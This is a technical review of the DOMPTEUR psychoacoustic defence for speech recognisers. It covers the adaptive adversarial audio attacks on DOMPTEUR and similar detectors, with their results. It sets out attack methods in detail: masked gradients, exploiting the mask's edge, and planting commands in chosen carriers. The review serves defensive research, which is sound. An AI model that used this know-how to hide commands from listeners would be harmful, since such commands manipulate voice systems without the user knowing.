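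The psychoacoustic mask changes from frame to frame. The band-pass filter always deletes the same frequencies:

$$T(n,k) = 0 \quad \text{if } f_k < f_{\min} \text{ or } f_k > f_{\max}$$

Here $f_k$ is the frequency of cell *k*, and the two cut-offs are 200 and 7,000 Hz in most of the experiments, so the filter removes 1,200 of the 8,000 Hz in the spectrogram. The equation in the paper has the inequality reversed and would delete the speech instead.

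Unlike the mask, the band-pass filter removes sounds that people can easily hear, such as a whistle at 7,500 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues reason that such frequencies contribute little to understanding speech and give an attacker more room to add perturbations. Callers understood one another on old telephone networks, which carried only about 300 to 3,400 Hz.

Eisenhofer and colleagues put the range of the human voice at about 300 to 5,000 Hz but chose a wider band. They trained new models for many combinations of cut-offs and kept the combination with the lowest word error rate. This choice favours accuracy over security, since a narrower band leaves an attacker fewer cells to change.

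The band-pass filter does not force a perturbation to be audible. An attacker who knows the cut-offs can keep the whole perturbation between 200 and 7,000 Hz, where only the psychoacoustic mask removes inaudible sound.

### Training from scratch

For each combination of margin and cut-offs, Eisenhofer and colleagues trained three networks from scratch on filtered speech and kept the best one. The training data was about 81 hours of people reading sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

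One reason to retrain the recognizer is that filtered speech differs from ordinary speech. A natural recording has some energy in almost every cell of the spectrogram, if only from room hum. The mask removes all energy from some cells, and a network trained only on ordinary speech may treat these gaps as evidence for particular speech sounds. This probably accounts for part of the extra errors that an unmodified Kaldi made on filtered speech.

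The filter may also remove cues that a network trained on ordinary recordings relies on. The network then has to rely more on the remaining cues, and it can learn how to weigh them only through further training. Training a new network from scratch goes further than adjusting an existing one, because the new network never receives the deleted sound.

Eisenhofer and colleagues switched off the psychoacoustic filter after training and found that their networks transcribed ordinary speech almost as well without it. They took this as a sign that the networks had learned to ignore the parts people cannot hear. However, the test used unaltered speech. A network that ignores faint room noise may still respond to a faint sound that an attacker has computed to influence it, so the result does not justify leaving the filter off.

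The filter protects against inaudible components by setting their cells to zero, so they cannot influence the network, whatever it has learned. Retraining makes this protection practical by restoring most of the accuracy lost to filtering.

The published software can also write filtered recordings back to ordinary audio files, so a developer could put the filter in front of a recogniser that takes raw sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues consider their method suitable for any recogniser. In such a system, though, the spectrogram cells that the filter set to zero would contain a little energy if the recogniser cut the sound into different frames, because the frames overlap.

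### Inaudible components and inaudible changes

If the mask does not remove a cell, any quiet change an attacker has made to that cell remains. This is an inference from the mask equation, not a finding of Eisenhofer and colleagues.

Whether a person can hear a perturbation *δ* depends, in the model, on the level of *δ* alone compared with the masking threshold of the carrier *x*. The filter cannot make that comparison, because it receives only the sum of the two:

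$$\text{inaudible: } L_\delta \leq \theta_x \qquad\qquad \text{deleted: } L_{x+\delta} \leq H_{x+\delta} + \Phi$$

If an attacker adds a 60 dB perturbation at 1,000 Hz to the 80 dB tone, its amplitude is a tenth of the tone's, because it is 20 dB weaker. Depending on how the two waves align, the combined amplitude is up to 10% higher or lower than the original tone's, a change of less than 1 dB. The perturbation is below the 71.6 dB threshold at this frequency, so it counts as masked in the model. But the cell still holds about 80 dB, so it passes through the filter at both Φ = 0 and Φ = 6 with the attacker's change intact.

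The masking model may overestimate how large a perturbation can be without being heard. By its formulas, the perturbation could rise to 71 dB and remain masked, but that would change the tone's amplitude by more than a third, or about 3 dB if the tone gets louder. People can usually notice when a steady tone becomes about 1 dB louder. Masking formulas are better suited to a separate sound hidden beneath a louder one than to a change in the louder sound itself. The 10% change in the example is close to the limit of what a careful listener could detect, but a real vowel changes constantly, which makes small errors in its level harder to notice.

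The filter greatly reduces how much an attacker can change each cell without being heard. Suppose the carrier has 30 dB at 1,200 Hz, hidden by the 80 dB tone. Without the filter, an attacker could raise this cell to 57 dB unheard, a change of 27 dB in the network's input. The filter sets the cell to zero whether or not the attacker has raised it, which leaves the attacker only changes of about 1 dB in the loud cells. Many small changes can still add up, however, and adversarial examples for images typically consist of such changes.

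An attacker can also exploit the hard edge of the mask. The filter deletes a component half a decibel below *H* + Φ, but raising that component by 1 dB takes a perturbation with only about 12% of its amplitude, which is some 18 dB weaker. For any margin up to 14 dB, that perturbation lies below *H*, so it is inaudible according to the psychoacoustic model. The cell then passes the filter, and the network's input jumps from zero to the component's full strength. Only cells near the edge allow this, and neighbouring frames and frequencies will limit how freely an attacker can flip them. A larger margin moves the edge to louder components but does not remove it.

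A codec such as MP3 rounds loud components to a limited set of values, choosing coarser steps where its hearing model predicts that nobody will notice the error. In a simplified example, an encoder with steps of 0.3 can store 0.9 or 1.2 but nothing in between. It stores a tone with amplitude 1.00 as 0.9. If an attacker raises the tone to 1.04, the encoder still stores 0.9, which removes the change. If the attacker raises it to 1.10, the encoder stores 1.2, which enlarges the change. DOMPTEUR would pass all three amplitudes to the network unchanged.

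Eisenhofer's earlier defense, which Ruhr-Universität Bochum described in 2019, ran recordings through an MP3 encoder before Kaldi processed them. Eisenhofer reported that the hidden commands then worked only with clearly audible static. DOMPTEUR keeps the encoder's hearing thresholds but leaves out its rounding. This makes the filter simpler and leaves loud speech undamaged, but it also removes any obstacle the rounding posed to small changes. That obstacle may have been small, since attackers had already found ways to include MP3 compression in their calculations.

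How much these gaps help an attacker depends on how strongly the trained network reacts to small changes in loud cells. Only attack experiments can measure this, because it can't be derived from the mask equation.

### Playback level and individual hearing

A digital file does not specify its playback volume, so the filter needs an assumed one. Software that scales the loudest component to 95 or 96 dB is set for playback far louder than conversation.

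Suppose someone plays a file with its loudest component at 60 dB, rather than the 96 dB that Qin and colleagues assume. A component at 3,000 Hz that the software places at 30 dB is then played at −6 dB, just below the threshold in quiet of about −4.6 dB. Nobody can hear it, but a filter without a margin keeps it unless a louder sound masks it on the software's scale. An attacker could use such components in pauses and other quiet passages, where little masks them.

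Quiet playback also has the opposite effect, because soft sounds mask higher frequencies less broadly than loud ones do. The 80 dB tone would reach the listener at 44 dB, and its threshold at 1,200 Hz would drop to about 7 dB in the room, which is 43 dB on the file's scale instead of 57. The filter would then delete components between 43 and 57 dB that the listener can hear, which loses some useful sound but does not help an attacker. Assuming loud playback therefore favours the attacker during pauses but the defender at frequencies just above a loud vowel.

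Hearing also varies from person to person, and the threshold describes only the average. Someone with sharper hearing can hear some of what the filter deletes, while someone who has lost 30 dB of sensitivity at high frequencies, as many older people have, will miss sounds that the filter passes to the recogniser. A margin of 12 dB would cover less than half of that loss, even if Φ corresponded exactly to decibels above the average threshold.

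Timing may be another source of error. Qin and colleagues' formulas treat each frame separately and ignore the ear's recovery after a loud sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues list this recovery among the effects their approach uses to remove inaudible sound, but they do not explain how their thresholds account for it. If a hearing model underestimates the effect, the filter keeps faint sounds that people cannot hear just after a loud syllable, and a larger margin would remove some of them.

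## Attack experiments against the filtered recogniser

Eisenhofer and colleagues first attacked DOMPTEUR with Schönherr and colleagues' original hiding method. It never worked, because the filter removes the parts of the signal where that method places the perturbation. They then built an adaptive attack that accounts for the filter, and its results are the main evidence on how much noise the filter forces an attacker to add.

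### The adaptive attack

Like the original, the attack works out which network outputs would lead the decoder to the attacker's sentence, then repeatedly nudges the recording towards those outputs. The nudges follow the gradient, which describes how the error would change if each cell of the spectrogram changed slightly. Eisenhofer and colleagues carry the gradient back through the psychoacoustic filter by multiplying it by the same mask *M* that the filter applies to the sound:

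$$\nabla_S = \nabla_T \odot M$$

$\nabla_T$ is the gradient for the filtered spectrogram, $\nabla_S$ is the gradient for the unfiltered one, and ⊙ is cell-by-cell multiplication. A cell that the filter deletes gets a gradient of zero, so the attacker puts no energy into sound that never reaches the network. The attack treats the band-pass filter the same way.

Eisenhofer and colleagues took 50 recordings of four to six seconds from the test set of the *Wall Street Journal* speech collection and used the target sentence "send secret financial report" for all of them. The sentence has 24 speech sounds, so the attacker had to fit about 4.8 into each second, a rate that Schönherr and colleagues had recommended. They chose the recordings and the sentence to be easy for the attacker. They also fed the files directly into the recogniser, with no loudspeaker or room in between.

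The researchers ran each attack for up to 2,000 rounds and repeated it with four step sizes (0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1), which set how much the recording changes in each round. (The published table lists the second as 0.01, but the text gives 0.10.) An attack counted as a success only if the recogniser output the target sentence without error. The researchers attacked DOMPTEUR at seven filter margins, always with the band-pass filter set to 200–7,000 Hz. For comparison, they also attacked an unmodified Kaldi with and without psychoacoustic hiding.

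### Results on speech

The table below combines the results of the four runs. For each recording, Eisenhofer and colleagues kept the working example with the highest SNRseg, that is, the least noise relative to the carrier. The mean covers only successful attacks, and the last column gives the least noisy example.

| System attacked | Successes out of 50 | Mean SNRseg (dB) | Best SNRseg (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
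| Unfiltered Kaldi, no hiding | 50 | 5.80 | 14.44 |
| Unfiltered Kaldi, with hiding | 37 | 8.71 | 18.50 |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 | 10.63 |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.85 | 8.31 |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 | 5.53 |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 | 3.23 |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 | −13.56 |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 13 | 2 | −13.71 | −11.73 |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 14 | 0 | none | none |

At Φ = 0, the filter deletes only sound that the hearing model classes as inaudible. The attack still succeeded on all 50 recordings, with a mean SNRseg 2.4 dB lower than for the unhidden attack on Kaldi and 5.4 dB lower than for the hidden one. Removing inaudible sound therefore stopped the hiding method, but an attacker who did not hide the noise needed only a little more of it than before. This may be partly because small changes to loud cells pass through the filter.

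Larger margins made the attack noisier and less successful. At Φ = 6 it still worked on 46 recordings, and the perturbation averaged about three times the carrier's energy. At Φ = 9 it worked on 27, with about five times the carrier's energy, and at Φ = 12 it worked on only 2. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin of at least 12, although accuracy on ordinary speech suffers at that setting.

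They found no working example at Φ = 14 but caution that other recordings might produce one. Fifty attempts can't rule this out, because an attack that worked on 5% of similar recordings would still fail all 50 times about one time in thirteen.

The attacker's best case matters as much as the mean, because an attacker can often choose the carrier. Someone planting a command in an online video can try fifty clips and publish the one that needs the least noise. At Φ = 9, the perturbation in the least noisy example had just under half the carrier's energy, while the mean corresponded to five times the carrier's energy. Every working example contained more noise than speech only at Φ = 12 and above.

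### The figure of 24.33 dB

In the introduction to their paper, Eisenhofer and colleagues write that they force the attacker to add an average of 24.33 dB of noise. The figure is the difference between two entries in the table:

$$8.71 - (-15.62) = 24.33 \text{ dB}$$

The first number is the mean for the hidden attack on unfiltered Kaldi, over 37 recordings. The second is the mean of only two successful attacks on DOMPTEUR at Φ = 12, with values of −13.56 and −17.69 dB, so a third success could have shifted it by several decibels. At Φ = 13, where the filter removes more sound, the same subtraction gives only 22.42 dB.

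The researchers also say the perturbation has ten times more energy than the original recording, which doesn't match their numbers. An SNRseg of −15.62 dB corresponds to about 36 times the recording's energy, and the 24.33 dB difference between the two attacks corresponds to a factor of about 270.

Settings with more successful attacks give smaller but more reliable figures. At Φ = 6, based on 46 recordings, the attacker's mean SNRseg was 13.4 dB lower than for the hidden attack on Kaldi and 10.5 dB lower than for the unhidden one. The unhidden attack is the fairer comparison because the adaptive attack doesn't try to hide its perturbations either. Compared with the unhidden attack, mean SNRseg at Φ = 12 fell by 21.42 dB, a figure Eisenhofer and colleagues also give, but this is based on the same two recordings.

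Averaging over successes alone adds a bias. Suppose three recordings need an SNRseg of −5, −11 and −20 dB before an attack works, and the search can't get below −12 dB. The first two attacks succeed, with a mean of −8 dB. A stronger filter then lowers the required SNRseg by 2 dB for each recording, to −7, −13 and −22 dB. Only the first attack now succeeds, so the mean rises to −7 dB and the attack appears less noisy, even though every recording has become harder to attack.

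This pattern appears in the DOMPTEUR results. With the smallest step size, successes fell from 10 to 4 between Φ = 6 and Φ = 9, while the mean SNRseg rose from 1.21 to 1.50 dB. The recordings on which the attack still succeeds at a high margin are probably the easy ones, so the means at high margins understate the noise this attack would need on a typical recording. But the hidden attack on Kaldi also failed on 13 recordings, and leaving those out probably makes it appear less noisy than it was. The first bias makes the headline figure too small and the second makes it too large, and the published averages don't show which is bigger. A better summary would be the median over all 50 recordings, counting each failure as noisier than any success.

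### The step size matters as much as the filter

Eisenhofer and colleagues observe that small steps give less noisy results but get stuck more often. Their results for each step size suggest that this trade-off explains much of the difference between the filtered and unfiltered systems. Each cell below gives the number of successes, followed by the mean SNRseg in decibels.

| Step size | Unfiltered Kaldi, no hiding | Φ = 0 | Φ = 6 | Φ = 12 |
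|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50; 5.80 | 31; 6.03 | 10; 1.21 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50; 2.15 | 38; 3.74 | 22; −0.68 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 49; −8.54 | 48; −3.78 | 42; −7.74 | 1; −13.56 |
| 1 | 50; −13.68 | 49; −7.44 | 43; −10.99 | 1; −17.69 |

With a step size of 1, the attack on unfiltered Kaldi left a perturbation with about 23 times the carrier's energy. The smallest step size had worked on all 50 recordings with only a quarter of the carrier's energy, so the extra noise came from the large steps overshooting.

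With the same large step, the attack on DOMPTEUR at Φ = 0 was about 6 dB less noisy than the attack on unfiltered Kaldi, with nearly the same number of successes. The filter seems to have helped the attacker, probably because the masked gradient kept the attack from adding noise to cells that the network never receives. The filtered system looks harder to attack in the combined results because small steps failed on 19 of the 50 recordings, which left only the noisier examples from larger steps.

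The two successful attacks at Φ = 12 used the two largest step sizes. At those settings, the attack on unfiltered Kaldi was on average only 5.0 and 4.0 dB less noisy. These comparisons are rough because each compares one recording with about fifty, but they suggest that much of the 24.33 dB comes from the large step sizes.

The filter may still be the reason small steps fail. But an attacker who has found a noisy example that works can then reduce the noise, as Qin and colleagues did in the second stage of their attack. Eisenhofer and colleagues don't describe such a stage, so their results don't show how far an attacker could reduce the noise.

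### Birdsong, music and longer sentences

Eisenhofer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 recordings of birdsong and 50 of music, again keeping the least noisy result from the four step sizes.

| System attacked | Birdsong: successes; mean SNRseg (dB) | Music: successes; mean SNRseg (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered Kaldi, no hiding | 50; 11.83 | 45; 23.26 |
| Unfiltered Kaldi, with hiding | 5; 17.76 | 3; 28.06 |
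| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 0 | 50; 9.58 | 50; 26.35 |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 6 | 31; −2.15 | 45; 16.03 |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 12 | 5; −12.25 | 3; 1.94 |

Attacks worked best with music as the carrier. At Φ = 0, they succeeded more often on the filtered system than on unfiltered Kaldi and needed about 3 dB less noise. At Φ = 6, they still succeeded on 45 of 50 recordings, with a perturbation of about a fortieth of the carrier's energy. Even at Φ = 12, the perturbation had less energy than the music in the three successful attacks.

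Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute the high values for music to its wide range between soft and loud passages, which affects the SNRseg. They write that the music examples had a similar absolute amount of noise to the speech examples and sounded similarly distorted. If so, the SNRseg is unsuitable for comparing different kinds of carrier, though it can still be used to compare margins within one kind. At Φ = 12, they calculate losses of 24.08 dB for birdsong and 21.32 dB for music, based on five and three successes respectively. They measure these losses against the unhidden attack on Kaldi, whereas the headline figure for speech uses the hidden one.

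The hidden attack did poorly on these carriers in 2021, although Schönherr and colleagues had made it work on 91 of 100 music recordings in 2019, using up to 5,000 rounds. It may have done worse in 2021 because it was limited to 2,000 rounds, or because of other settings. The weak result also means that the comparison attack on speech, which succeeded 37 times out of 50, was probably not the strongest available.

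The researchers also tested shorter and longer target sentences, which required between 1 and 20 speech sounds per second. They ran 20 attacks at each rate, 400 in total, with up to 1,000 rounds each. The attacks needed more noise as the rate rose to about 12 sounds per second, after which the noise stayed roughly level. The researchers conclude that their rate of 4.8 sounds per second was adequate.

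A real attacker could do better than this rate. "Unlock the front door" has 15 speech sounds, so fitting it into a five-second recording takes only 3 per second, and a longer song would lower the rate further. Eisenhofer and colleagues ran this test only at Φ = 0, so it is not known whether a short command would succeed at Φ = 12.

### The band-pass filter on its own

Eisenhofer and colleagues also switched off the psychoacoustic filter and attacked recognisers that had only a band-pass filter. They used 20 speech recordings and ran the attack for up to 1,000 rounds.

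| Frequencies kept (Hz) | Successes out of 20 | Mean SNRseg (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 300–7,000 | 18 | 7.82 |
| 300–5,000 | 18 | 7.55 |
| 300–3,000 | 11 | 7.27 |
| 500–7,000 | 20 | 8.45 |
| 500–5,000 | 17 | 7.90 |
| 500–3,000 | 12 | 7.39 |

The SNRseg hardly depended on the band. Narrowing the band from 6,500 to 2,500 Hz worsened the attacker's SNRseg by about 1 dB, since the attacker knows the cut-offs and moves the perturbation inside them. All six values are slightly better for the attacker than the 5.80 dB on unfiltered Kaldi, but the recordings and the number of rounds differ, so the comparison isn't direct. The band-pass filter did make the attack succeed less often. When the recogniser received nothing above 3,000 Hz, about four in ten attacks failed, though some might have succeeded with more rounds.

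Fakih, Kanj and colleagues (2023), in *AudioFool*, make the same point about attackers who know which band-pass filter is in use. Their method builds the perturbation from a chosen set of frequencies, so the attacker can leave out those that the filter removes. They tested it only on two undefended classifiers that recognise single words in recordings sampled 8,000 times a second, which contain nothing above 4,000 Hz. A single perturbation built this way and reused for every recording changed the classifier's answer between 51% and 96% of the time. Its strongest frequencies lay around 500 and 1,000 Hz, which a speech filter has to keep. These attacks only had to cause some wrong answer, which is much easier than making a recogniser output a chosen sentence.

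In the main experiment, the increase in noise with Φ comes from the psychoacoustic filter, because the band-pass filter was the same at every margin.

### Signs that the attack was too weak

Eisenhofer and colleagues expect attackers without inside knowledge to need more noise, and think a smaller margin might be enough when a loudspeaker plays the sound in a room. They followed advice from Florian Tramèr and colleagues to keep an adaptive attack as simple as possible while removing every obstacle to the search, but two features of the experiment suggest an obstacle remained.

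At Φ = 14, the attack found no perturbation that produced the target sentence for any of the 50 recordings, even though the researchers set no limit on noise and the attack could have replaced the carrier with a recording of the command. DOMPTEUR still transcribed ordinary speech fairly well at this setting, so a successful perturbation must exist for most of the recordings. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued in 2018 that an attack without limits should reach 100% success, and that if it doesn't, the defense is probably obstructing the gradient.

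Replacing the carrier entirely might take less noise than the attack used. To replace a steady sound with an unrelated one of equal loudness, the perturbation must cancel the first and add the second. This takes twice the carrier's energy, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of −3 dB. For speech the SNRseg would be lower, by an amount that depends on the recording, because any sound added during the carrier's pauses counts heavily. The two examples at Φ = 12 reached −13.56 and −17.69 dB. If no better attack exists, DOMPTEUR has achieved its goal in terms of loudness, since the attacker gains little over playing the command openly. But if the search missed a solution this simple, its results are poor evidence that no better attack exists.

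The hard edge of the mask also hinders the attacker. A deleted cell has a gradient of zero, so the attacker can't see from the gradient that raising the component slightly would carry it past the filter. As the margin grows, the filter deletes more cells, and the attacker loses gradient information about more components. This could contribute to the collapse between Φ = 9 and Φ = 12, although a real gain in robustness would produce the same drop.

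The mask also depends on the recording the attacker is changing. In the code that Eisenhofer and colleagues published, the attack updates the hearing thresholds only after a set number of rounds. Between updates it uses an old mask, so a cell that passes the old mask may no longer pass the filter. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had also described a general remedy for steps that give no usable gradient: replacing them with a smooth approximation when computing the adjustments to the recording. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not mention trying this.

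The researchers argue that the attack had gone as far as it could, because the word error rate against the target had levelled off within 2,000 rounds. But the error rate also levels off when a search gets stuck, which they say tends to happen with small steps.

The adaptive attack searches for any perturbation that works, and its description includes no penalty for sound above the hearing threshold. Even a perfect search would therefore not directly test whether every successful attack is audible. To test that, an attacker should look for the successful perturbation that exceeds the threshold by the least.

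### Equalisation and other ways to stay quiet

In *Beyond L_p clipping*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021) shape perturbations more finely with equalisation, which turns individual frequencies up or down like the tone controls on a stereo. They object to capping a perturbation's sample values because cutting the peaks off a sound wave creates new frequencies.

In each round, the attacker computes an adjustment to the recording, converts it to a spectrogram and rescales each cell to the carrier's masking threshold at that frequency and moment. The attacker then converts the result back to sound and adds a scaled-down copy to the recording. Abdullah and colleagues tested this on 100 audiobook clips with 50 target phrases each. They report success rates of 100% against DeepSpeech and 76% against Wav2Letter, a recogniser that takes raw sound, and write that Carlini and Wagner's older attack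 also fell short of 100% on Wav2Letter.

They then asked 100 people to compare six of their adversarial examples with examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack. For each pair, between 83% and 97% of the listeners judged the older attack noisier. These pairs did not include untouched recordings, so the test shows that equalisation reduces the noise but not that it makes the noise inaudible. As printed, the method also limits only what each round adds, so the total could exceed the threshold over a thousand rounds.

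Abdullah and colleagues argue that equalisation is necessary because the earlier hiding attacks fail on recognisers that take raw sound. Attackers have since used a masking term against Wav2Vec, which takes raw sound, so that claim was too broad. Equalisation is relevant to DOMPTEUR because it gives the attacker control over each cell. DOMPTEUR's filter would delete much of the perturbation produced by the published version. An attacker could adapt it by leaving the deleted cells alone and adding sound where the carrier is loud enough to pass the filter, or by allowing a small excess over the threshold where nothing else works. Whether this would beat the simple adaptive attack depends on how sensitive the trained network is to such changes, which nobody seems to have measured.

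Attackers have also become stricter about what counts as inaudible. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) describes attacks on software that removes background noise from speech. The attack accounts for masking over time as well as between frequencies, and it limits the perturbation to a safety margin below the hearing model's thresholds. Qin and colleagues used the computed thresholds without a margin. In a comparison of the attack's components, each version ran for 5,000 rounds, more than twice as many as the attack on DOMPTEUR.

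DOMPTEUR's design should defeat some newer attacks. Wu and Rajan (2022), in *Catch Me If You Can*, change only the components of a recording that louder sounds mask. One version raises them to the masking threshold, and another deletes them. Neither requires knowledge of the recogniser, and both aim to cause any wrong transcript rather than a chosen one. The deletion version does nearly what DOMPTEUR's filter does at Φ = 0, so a recogniser trained on filtered speech should produce almost the same transcript before and after the attack, provided the attack and the filter estimate the threshold similarly. Wu and Rajan tested three ordinary recognisers (DeepSpeech, Sphinx and Google's speech service) and a detector called WaveGuard, but not DOMPTEUR.

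No independent attack on DOMPTEUR appears to have been published as of October 2026, although Eisenhofer and colleagues released their code and trained models with the paper.

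## Attack experiments on other systems modelled on hearing

Other researchers have built and attacked recognisers and detectors that use ideas related to DOMPTEUR's but do not copy it. Some delete masked sound, some imitate other features of hearing or the workings of the vocal tract, and some only cut high frequencies. The researchers also measured their attacks in different ways, so figures from different studies can rarely be compared.

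### Recognisers that compute hearing-like features

Shah and Raj came closest to repeating the experiment on a modern recogniser. They trained Conformers, networks that map sound features directly to text, on 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks, almost twelve times as much speech as DOMPTEUR was trained on. They changed the features the network received and kept the network itself nearly the same.

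Their baseline was the log-mel spectrogram, the usual input for current recognisers. It groups the cells of a spectrogram into 80 bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, and takes the logarithm of each band. The ear also resolves low frequencies more finely, so this baseline is already partly modelled on hearing. Gammatone features also use such bands, but with a filter shape closer to that of the ear's frequency channels. Alongside FreqMask, they tested GammFreqMask, a variant that groups the cells into gammatone bands before deleting masked sound.

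Another of their features, DoGSpec, imitates lateral suppression, in which the ear's response to one frequency weakens when neighbouring frequencies sound too. For each band *i*, the software builds two gammatone filters around the same centre, the second wider than the first, and subtracts them at every frequency *j*:

$$G_d[i,j] = G_1[i,j] - G_\alpha[i,j]$$

The difference is positive near the centre and negative on either side, so energy at neighbouring frequencies lowers the band's value. The software then rescales the filter and takes the cube root of its output. Unlike FreqMask, it does not remove components below a cut-off.

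Shah and Raj ran Qin and colleagues' hidden attack on these systems, using only ten recordings because the attack takes so much computing. The table gives their results for the Conformers. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in the table covers the whole recording, unlike the segmental SNR in the DOMPTEUR experiments. The last column gives the percentage points that ordinary noise added to the WER.

| Features | WER on clean speech (%) | SNR of the attack (dB) | WER against the attacker's sentence (%) | WER added by ordinary noise |
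|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel | 5.25 | 21.3 | 6.62 | 23.73 |
| Plain log spectrogram | 4.66 | 15.0 | 3.68 | 21.93 |
| Gammatone | 4.65 | 15.2 | 13.24 | 20.02 |
| FreqMask | 5.71 | 10.8 | 19.12 | 26.75 |
| GammFreqMask | 5.02 | 10.1 | 7.35 | 22.21 |
| DoGSpec | 5.27 | 8.6 | 0.00 | 21.03 |

With log-mel features, the perturbation had less than a hundredth of the carrier's energy. With FreqMask it had about a twelfth, and with DoGSpec about a seventh. These differences are large, but the test used only ten recordings, and on most systems the attack did not fully succeed. The percentages in the fourth column are all consistent with the ten target sentences having 136 words in total. If so, the FreqMask recogniser got 26 of the attacker's words wrong, the log-mel recogniser 9, and the DoGSpec recogniser none.

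Shah and Raj suspect that FreqMask looks as robust as it does partly because of gradient masking, since the attack on it ended with the most wrong words even though it had not added the most noise. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had warned about such obfuscated gradients. DOMPTEUR's filter has the same hard edge as FreqMask, so its robustness may be overstated for the same reason.

The comparison with log-mel features also overstates the effect of masking. A plain log spectrogram contains no model of hearing, yet it lowered the attacker's SNR from 21.3 to 15.0 dB. Gammatone and GammFreqMask are a fairer comparison because they differ only in the masking step, which lowered the attacker's SNR from 15.2 to 10.1 dB. This drop of about 5 dB is close to the 5.4 dB that Eisenhofer and colleagues found between the hidden attack on plain Kaldi and the attack on DOMPTEUR at Φ = 0. The match is rough,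 since the two groups used different ratios and attacks, but it suggests that deleting masked sound with no margin makes attacks modestly noisier on more than one recogniser. The much larger effects in the DOMPTEUR experiments appeared at margins of 6 dB and above, and Shah and Raj used no margin.

DoGSpec gives clearer evidence that the attack needs more noise, because the attack succeeded completely and still needed 12.7 dB more than with log-mel features. The gap was similar on a larger network, a Branchformer with 104 million parameters (13.6 against 25.1 dB), though there the attack on DoGSpec got 11% of the target words wrong. But DoGSpec does not delete inaudible sound. Shah and Raj describe lateral suppression as occurring even when the neighbouring sound is too faint to hear, so an inaudible component can still change a DoGSpec feature, and the design does not rule out an inaudible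 attack.

Shah and Raj conclude that a perturbation at 8.6 dB would be very noticeable and would probably make the speech harder to understand. They did not test this with listeners or report how far the perturbation exceeded the masking threshold, which would have been a better guide to audibility than the SNR.

They also ran an untargeted attack, in which the attacker has no particular sentence in mind. DoGSpec held up best at every noise level, the plain log spectrogram came second, and log-mel features did worst. FreqMask and GammFreqMask did about as well as gammatone features without masking and much worse than DoGSpec, so deleting masked sound gave little protection against this attack.

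On clean speech, FreqMask made about one more error in 200 words than log-mel features. The gap grew on LibriSpeech's harder test recordings, where the WER was 7.85% against 6.04% even with a language model. FreqMask also did worse than log-mel features on Speech Robust Bench, a collection of over a hundred kinds of noise and distortion that Shah and Raj used to test ordinary noise. A likely reason is that loud background noise raises the computed threshold, which makes the filter delete speech. DoGSpec beat log-mel features by 2.7 points on the Conformer, but did worse by 0.4 to 2.9 points on three Branchformers that Shah and Raj trained on audiobooks, recorded talks and Spanish speech.

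Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, modelled a later stage of hearing, the auditory cortex, in a wake-word detector, the small program that listens for a word such as "Alexa". The detector's neural network receives its input through 48 filters, copied from measurements of neurons in ferrets, that pick out patterns rising, falling or pulsing at rates typical of speech. The researchers attacked it with universal perturbations, single noises that work on any recording. At equal strength, these noises did less damage to the cortical detector than to an ordinary one. Kavalerov and colleagues did not try to hide the noises, which they describe as audible even at an SNR of 25 dB, so the experiment shows that the attack is harder but not whether a successful one must be audible. The cortical detector also missed 10% of wake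 words, against 7% for the ordinary one, when both were set to allow one false alarm in ten hours.

### Rebuilding the speech to check it

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) adds a detector to an unmodified recogniser. The detector transcribes each recording before and after a transformation, and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much. A mild transformation usually preserves the transcript of ordinary speech but tends to disrupt the attacker's sentence.

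They tried five transformations. The first rounds each sample to 6 bits, the second lowers the sampling rate and restores it, and the third turns down the lowest and highest frequencies. The other two take the speech apart and rebuild it. Mel inversion keeps only the strength of 80 mel bands, then estimates the discarded timing of the individual waves to produce a new recording. Linear prediction describes the resonances of the speaker's vocal tract with 20 numbers for each 25 milliseconds, then rebuilds the speech by passing random noise through those resonances.

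Against attackers who ignored the detector, all five worked. The adaptive attacker has to make both transcripts come out as the target sentence *y′*. With *g* for the transformation and *ℓ* for the recogniser's error, the attacker solves:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \ell(x+\delta,\, y') + \ell(g(x+\delta),\, y') \quad \text{such that} \quad \max |\delta| \leq \varepsilon$$

The cap *ε* limits the change to any one audio sample, on a scale that runs to 32,768. Hussain and colleagues took 100 Common Voice clips and attacked DeepSpeech for 5,000 rounds per clip, lowering the cap by a fifth each time the attack succeeded. They used approximations for transformations that give no usable gradient, and for linear prediction they also gave the attacker the exact random noise that the detector would use.

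The third column of the next table compares the perturbation's peak with the carrier's. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary recording. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Transformation | Mean largest change to a sample | Relative to the carrier's peak (dB) | Attacker's exact sentence after the transformation (%) | AUC |
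|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no detector) | 81 | −45.3 | n/a | n/a |
| Low and high frequencies turned down | 92 | −44.1 | 72 | 0.45 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 215 | −36.7 | 81 | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −32.7 | 78 | 0.31 |
| Linear prediction, cap 500 | 500 | −29.4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Linear prediction, cap 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Linear prediction, cap 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 | 73 | 0.21 |
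| Mel inversion, cap 500 | 500 | −29.4 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion, cap 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion, cap 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 | 31 | 0.48 |

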